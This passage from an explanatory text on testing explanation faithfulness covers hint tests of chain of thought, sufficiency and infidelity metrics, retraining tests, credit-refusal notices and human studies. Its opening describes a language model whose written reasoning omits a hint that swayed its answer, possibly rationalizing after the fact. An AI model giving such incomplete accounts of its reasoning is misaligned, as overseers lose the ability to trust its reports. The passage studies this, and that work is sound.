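Suppose the chain of thought argues for answer C without mentioning the professor. The test shows that the professor's remark affected the answer and that the text left it out. It doesn't show how the remark affected the answer, because the same result could arise in several ways. The model may have deferred to the professor and made up the argument afterwards. The remark may instead have led it to look for an argument for C, which it then found convincing. Or the remark may have made C more likely just by mentioning that letter, as any other mention would have.

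Further tests can narrow down what happened, though none of them gives a complete account. If a stranger's remark has the same effect as a professor's, deference to expertise becomes a less likely explanation. If deleting the argument from the chain of thought changes the answer back to A, the argument probably played a part as well.

Language models often give different answers to the same question by chance. If a model answers C in 20% of runs without the hint and in 60% of runs with it, the hint has an effect. But if the hint never prevents a C answer, a third of the C answers given with it would have occurred anyway. So when the model answers C in a single run and its explanation doesn't mention the hint, we can't tell whether the explanation omitted a cause or the hint made no difference to that answer.

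Whether an omission makes an explanation false also depends on what the explanation claims. The explanation "The claim is false, because the article dates the treaty to 1848" claims that the date mattered, but not that nothing else did. Like the bank's counterfactual that leaves out the applicant's sex, it can be true and still mislead someone who takes it as complete. The hint test doesn't check whether the date mattered. To check that, one has to change the date in the article and ask the model again.

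## How is faithfulness tested, and why do the tests disagree?

Changing a date and running the model again tests one claim about one feature. Most published tests of faithfulness apply the same idea to whole explanations by altering some of the input's features, running the model again and turning the change in output into a score. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) cites a review that found more than 400 metrics for evaluating explanations. It is hard to tell from a metric's name what it measures, because papers may use one term for different quantities or different terms for the same quantity (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, 2022).

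### Three common tests

Let s be the model's score for the prediction in question, such as the probability of the predicted class. DeYoung and colleagues proposed two tests for rationales in 2020:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only the rationale kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with the rationale removed)

A good rationale has a low sufficiency score, because the selected features alone should keep the output high. It also has a high comprehensiveness score, because removing those features should lower the output.

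Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, is a test for attributions. It lowers the features by random amounts I₁, …, I_d and compares the actual change in output with the change that the scores φ₁, …, φ_d predict:

infidelity = E[ (φ₁I₁ + … + φ_dI_d − [s(x) − s(x − I)])² ]

An infidelity of 0 means that the scores predicted every change exactly.

Suppose a model scores how negative a restaurant review is. Feature a is 1 if the first sentence contains "awful", b is 1 if the second sentence does, and c is 1 if the review contains "slow". The score is

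s = 0.8 · max(a, b) + 0.2 · c

In the review to be explained, all three features are 1, so the score is 1. Removing a word sets its feature to 0.

| Rationale | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| {a} | 0.2 | 0 |
| {c} | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| {a, b} | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| {a, c} | 0 | 0.2 |
| {a, b, c} | 0 | 1 |

Of the two single-word rationales, {a} is better by sufficiency and {c} by comprehensiveness. One "awful" alone keeps the score at 0.8, but removing it changes nothing because the other remains. Removing "slow" lowers the score by 0.2, but "slow" alone gives a score of only 0.2. The same conflict arises between {a, b} and {a, c}. The whole review does best on both tests, so it makes sense to compare only rationales of similar size. DeYoung and colleagues also average each test over rationales of several fixed lengths, from the top 1% of the words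 to the top 50%.

Infidelity can rank the same two attributions in opposite orders, depending on which words the test removes. One example is the attribution (0, 0, 0.2) and the Shapley values for a baseline of three zeros, (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). If the test removes one word at a time, the infidelity is 0 for (0, 0, 0.2) and about 0.11 for the Shapley values. If it always removes all three words, the output falls by 1. The Shapley values sum to 1, so their infidelity is 0, while (0, 0, 0.2) sums to only 0.2 and has an infidelity of 0.64.

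According to Sarpong and Commey, Yeh and colleagues also derived the attribution with the lowest infidelity for any given way of altering the input. This attribution solves a least-squares problem much like LIME's. Comparing methods by infidelity therefore favours whichever method alters inputs in the same way as the test.

The sufficiency test is also much weaker than the definition of a sufficient reason, because it tries only one replacement for the missing features. For the sensor alarm at (2, −1), setting the second reading to 0 leaves the alarm on, so the first sensor gets a perfect sufficiency score, even though the alarm would be off at (2, −3).

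### The choices behind a test

Shanklin and colleagues describe a test of this kind as three choices:

- Comparisons: which changed inputs the test compares with the original.
- Assessment: which response by the model counts in the explanation's favour.
- Aggregation: how the results are combined, usually as an average but sometimes as a correlation.

They rewrite eight published tests in this form. Infidelity and one other test check whether attribution scores predict changes in the output. Comprehensiveness and two others check whether changing the highlighted features changes the output. Sufficiency and the remaining two check whether the output stays the same, or stays high, when the other features change.

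Tests with the same general aim can score the same feature differently. At (2, −1), replacing the second sensor's reading with 0 raises the output from 1 to 2. Comprehensiveness measures how far the output falls, so this rise gives the second sensor a score of −1. A related test, the prediction gap on important features, measures the size of the change in either direction, so the same rise would count in the sensor's favour.

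Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible sources of disagreement. People may have different concepts of faithfulness, specify a shared concept differently, or measure the same quantity with different errors. They argue that the eight tests specify a shared concept differently. The restaurant example supports their view over the measurement-error explanation, since every number in the table is exact. Highlighting a word may mean that the output depends on the word or that the word is enough to support the output, and requiring an explanation to be accurate doesn't determine which.

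Their case against different concepts of faithfulness is weaker. All eight tests judge explanations by the model's outputs, but the scheme includes only tests that work this way. It leaves out tests that alter the model, for example by swapping its internal states. Someone who wants an explanation to match the model's reasoning, as Jacovi and Goldberg do, has a different concept of faithfulness and could reject all eight.

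### Reasons for refusing credit

Shanklin and colleagues think the setting in which people use an explanation can settle some of these choices. Their example is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit. The duty to state the "principal reasons" for the refusal goes back to 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

According to Shanklin and colleagues, recent changes have left this duty in place. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that the duty applies in full to decisions made by complex algorithms. The bureau withdrew that guidance in 2025. In April 2026 it removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, which implements the Act, so the regulation no longer covers discrimination shown only by a practice's effects. Neither step changed the Act's requirement to give reasons or the official interpretation of how to do so.

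Under that interpretation, the reasons in a notice must describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, not merely plausible ones, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the rules do not prescribe one method for choosing the reasons.

In 2022, researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method that groups related features into factors and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the two scores among the factors, and the notice names the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues prove that this method ranks notices of a given length exactly as a certain faithfulness test would, so they can ask whether the law supports the choices behind that test.

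The choice of reference profile can change the main reason given for a refusal. Suppose the applicant has missed two payments and uses 60% of her card limit. Each missed payment adds 1 to her risk score, and each 10% of the limit in use adds 0.4.

| Reference profile | Share of missed payments | Share of card use |
|---|---|---|
| Barely approved: one missed payment, 30% in use | 1 | 1.2 |
| Strong: no missed payments, 20% in use | 2 | 1.6 |

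Card use is the main reason in the first comparison, and missed payments are in the second.

Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference close to the threshold for approval, because the notice should show the applicant where she fell short. The official interpretation gives this view some support, since one of its two example methods compares her with applicants at or slightly above the passing score. But the other compares her with all applicants, so the rules don't require a reference near the threshold.

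The law gives less guidance on factors that act together. In another example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high card use together raise the risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit enquiries by 2.5. The Shapley method credits 2 each to credit history and card use, so a notice that lists two reasons would name late payments and enquiries. But correcting the card use alone would lower the score by 4. If that entry was an error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

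Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't always work either. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one changes nothing, just like removing one "awful" from the review. Both factors would drop out of the notice. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice of method open, so lenders can choose between defensible methods that give different reasons for the same refusal.

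### Inputs with missing parts

Reviews with words deleted are often unlike the data the model was trained on, so a fall in the output may only show how the model reacts to fragments. The value used to replace deleted inputs also affects the result. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) cites the criticism that such tests favour explanation methods that use the same replacement value as the test.

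Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) in 2019 to avoid this problem. ROAR removes the features that an explanation method ranks highest in each input and trains a new model on what remains. Because the new model is trained on inputs with gaps, the gaps are no longer off-distribution. The explanation method does well if removing its highest-ranked features reduces accuracy much more than removing the same number at random. A companion test, KAR (keep and retrain), keeps only the highest-ranked features.

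However, the explanation describes the original model, not the new one. If the original model uses only the first of the two thermometers that always agree, the attribution (1, 0) is right and (0, 1) is wrong. But whichever thermometer ROAR removes, the new model can learn to use the other without losing accuracy, so both attributions get the same result.

Sarpong and Commey call ROAR one of the more defensible criteria of faithfulness because it controls for unusual inputs. ROAR does control for them, but like LOCO, it measures how much useful information the removed features add to the remaining ones, so it is a poor test of claims about a particular model. Training the original model on inputs with parts missing, as the developers of Steerling-8B did, would let a test avoid unusual inputs and still assess claims about that model, but an outside auditor usually can't do this.

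### Selections that give away the answer

With retraining, the choice of which features to highlight can also reveal the prediction to the new model. Suppose a bank's model decides on income alone, and an explanation method highlights the applicant's age whenever the model approves her and her postcode whenever it refuses her. If KAR blanks out everything except the highlighted feature, the new model can learn that a visible age means approval and a visible postcode means refusal. It could then reproduce every decision, and the explanation would pass even though neither feature affected the original model's decisions.

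The same effect can make a good explanation fail ROAR. If the method highlights different features for approvals and refusals, the pattern of missing features reveals the decision, so accuracy may stay high even though the important features were removed.

This trick doesn't work on the ordinary sufficiency test, because the original model never learned the code. A tester who needs a second model can train it on inputs with gaps in random places, so that the position of a gap is unrelated to the decision.

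People can learn such a code too. Colin and colleagues imagine an attribution that only encodes the model's prediction. Anyone looking at it could name the prediction every time without understanding the model. So in their experiments, participants saw explanations while learning about the model but not during the test.

### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can compare an explanation with the words or image regions that people marked as relevant, but this measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, because the model may rely on something else. They therefore build tasks in which they know what the model uses. In a protocol that Sarpong and Commey attribute to Bastings and colleagues, researchers plant a telltale word in the training texts and confirm that the model relies on it. A faithful explanation should then rank that word near the top.

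Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish the true explanation of how the data arise from the true explanation of how the model behaves. The two conflict for suppressor variables, such as the second sensor. At the readings (0, 1), the output is 1. It stays at 1 if only the second reading is kept and falls to 0 if that reading is removed. An explanation that selects only the second sensor therefore gets the best possible scores for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, although that sensor's reading alone carries no information about the signal. These scores are correct for the model, but benchmarks such as *XAI-TRIS* would count the explanation as wrong.

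Miró-Nicolau and colleagues test explanations of a model's behaviour, starting from FunnyBirds, an existing collection of computer-generated birds with six parts, such as a beak and wings. A part's true importance is how much the model's output falls when that part is removed. The training images include birds with missing parts, so removing a part doesn't create an unfamiliar input. The model doesn't have to be accurate, because the test concerns only how the model behaves.

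They turned the birds into silhouettes and the silhouettes' outlines into time series. They also made a tabular dataset with three features. They then compared nine explanation methods with the true importance, using a measure of overlap on which 1 is a perfect match. No method averaged more than 0.38 on the silhouettes, and the best result on the time series was 0.52. On the tabular data, the gradient reached 0.98, compared with 0.64 for integrated gradients, 0.60 for KernelSHAP and 0.56 for LIME.

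Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that current methods have significant limitations, but the test's definition of true importance explains the results for the table more simply. It defines a feature's true importance as the change in output when the feature's value falls by 0.01. This is almost exactly the slope divided by 100, so the gradient was bound to do well. Integrated gradients and KernelSHAP compared each case with a baseline of zero, so they measured the effect of a different change.

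Removing one part at a time also misses the importance of parts that can stand in for each other. In the restaurant review, this procedure would give a true importance of (0, 0, 0.2), as if "awful" didn't matter. The choice of comparisons therefore affects the "ground truth" too. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues add that synthetic data may not capture the complexity of real applications, and they recommend using such benchmarks alongside tests on real data.

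### Do better scores mean more useful explanations?

Colin and colleagues tested whether explanations help people predict a model's decisions. They recruited 1,150 people online for three tasks with image classifiers. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's predictions, with or without heatmaps. They then predicted the model's decisions on seven new images without heatmaps.

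In one task, a network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background instead of the animal. After three rounds, participants who had studied heatmaps from Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, correctly predicted 84% of the network's decisions, compared with 63% for participants without explanations. Some methods also helped in a task with leaves from two plant families, but none helped people predict when a network would confuse two species of fox.

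Colin and colleagues compared these results with the deletion score, a faithfulness metric that Li and Ting also used to judge DFAX. In the two tasks where explanations helped, the least useful methods were among those with the best scores. This evidence is limited to one metric, six methods and networks that are long outdated, but it shows that a good score on such a metric does not guarantee a useful explanation.

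One reason may be that an explanation can be correct and still leave out what people need. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows where the important features are, but not what they are. Knowing that a fox's ears mattered doesn't tell people which ear shape the network associates with which species. Usefulness also depends on what other information people have. In a fact-checking study, Sun found that two types of explanation were similarly useful, and suggests that easy access to the evidence may have made up for the limitations of both.

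More recent work has mostly compared metrics with people's ratings. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) reports that automated metrics for counterfactual explanations align only weakly with human judgements, and that combining several metrics doesn't reliably help. *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (2024) also found a rather weak correlation between human ratings and a faithfulness metric for image explanations. These results don't show that the metrics are bad tests of faithfulness, because people may give high ratings to explanations that are plausible but wrong. High ratings don't establish that an explanation is useful either, so *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) measures how useful people find an explanation separately from how well it helps them predict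 the model's behaviour.

Tests of language models' written explanations face the same problem. Sun examined whether training a model to score better on one metric of chain-of-thought faithfulness also improves its scores on others, and concluded that current metrics measure different notions of faithfulness.

### What a faithfulness claim has to state

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions. Its items include the output being explained, the definition of a feature, the reference inputs, the random seeds and at least one measure of faithfulness. They illustrate it with Shapley values for a model that predicts the probability of loan default. The example report gives an infidelity of 0.012 for random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

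An infidelity of 0.012 corresponds to a typical error of about 11 percentage points in predicting a change, since its square root is about 0.11. A reader still can't tell whether that is good without knowing how much the output usually changes. An explanation that scored every feature 0 would have an infidelity equal to the average squared change in the output. If that were also about 0.012, the Shapley values would be no better than scores of 0.

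The test also doesn't fit the explanation. Infidelity with small random noise measures how well the scores work as slopes, but Shapley values describe contributions relative to reference cases. Correct Shapley values can therefore do badly on this test. For others to be able to check a claim of faithfulness, a report should state:

- which output of which model the explanation concerns, and what counts as a feature
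- what the explanation claims, such as that the output depends on the highlighted features or that these features are enough to support it
- how the test changed the input, including any replacement values, and whether the model was trained on similar inputs
- which responses would count against the claim, and how the results were combined
- the result for a simple alternative, such as a random selection of the same size, and the uncertainty of both results
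- why this test suits the purpose of the explanation, and whether anyone used it to tune the explanation method

For the restaurant model, such a report might state that the highlighted words are the ones the negativity score depends on. It could add that deleting the three highest-ranked words from each of 1,000 new reviews lowered the score by 0.30 on average, while deleting three random words lowered it by 0.08. It could also state that the model had been trained on reviews with missing words.
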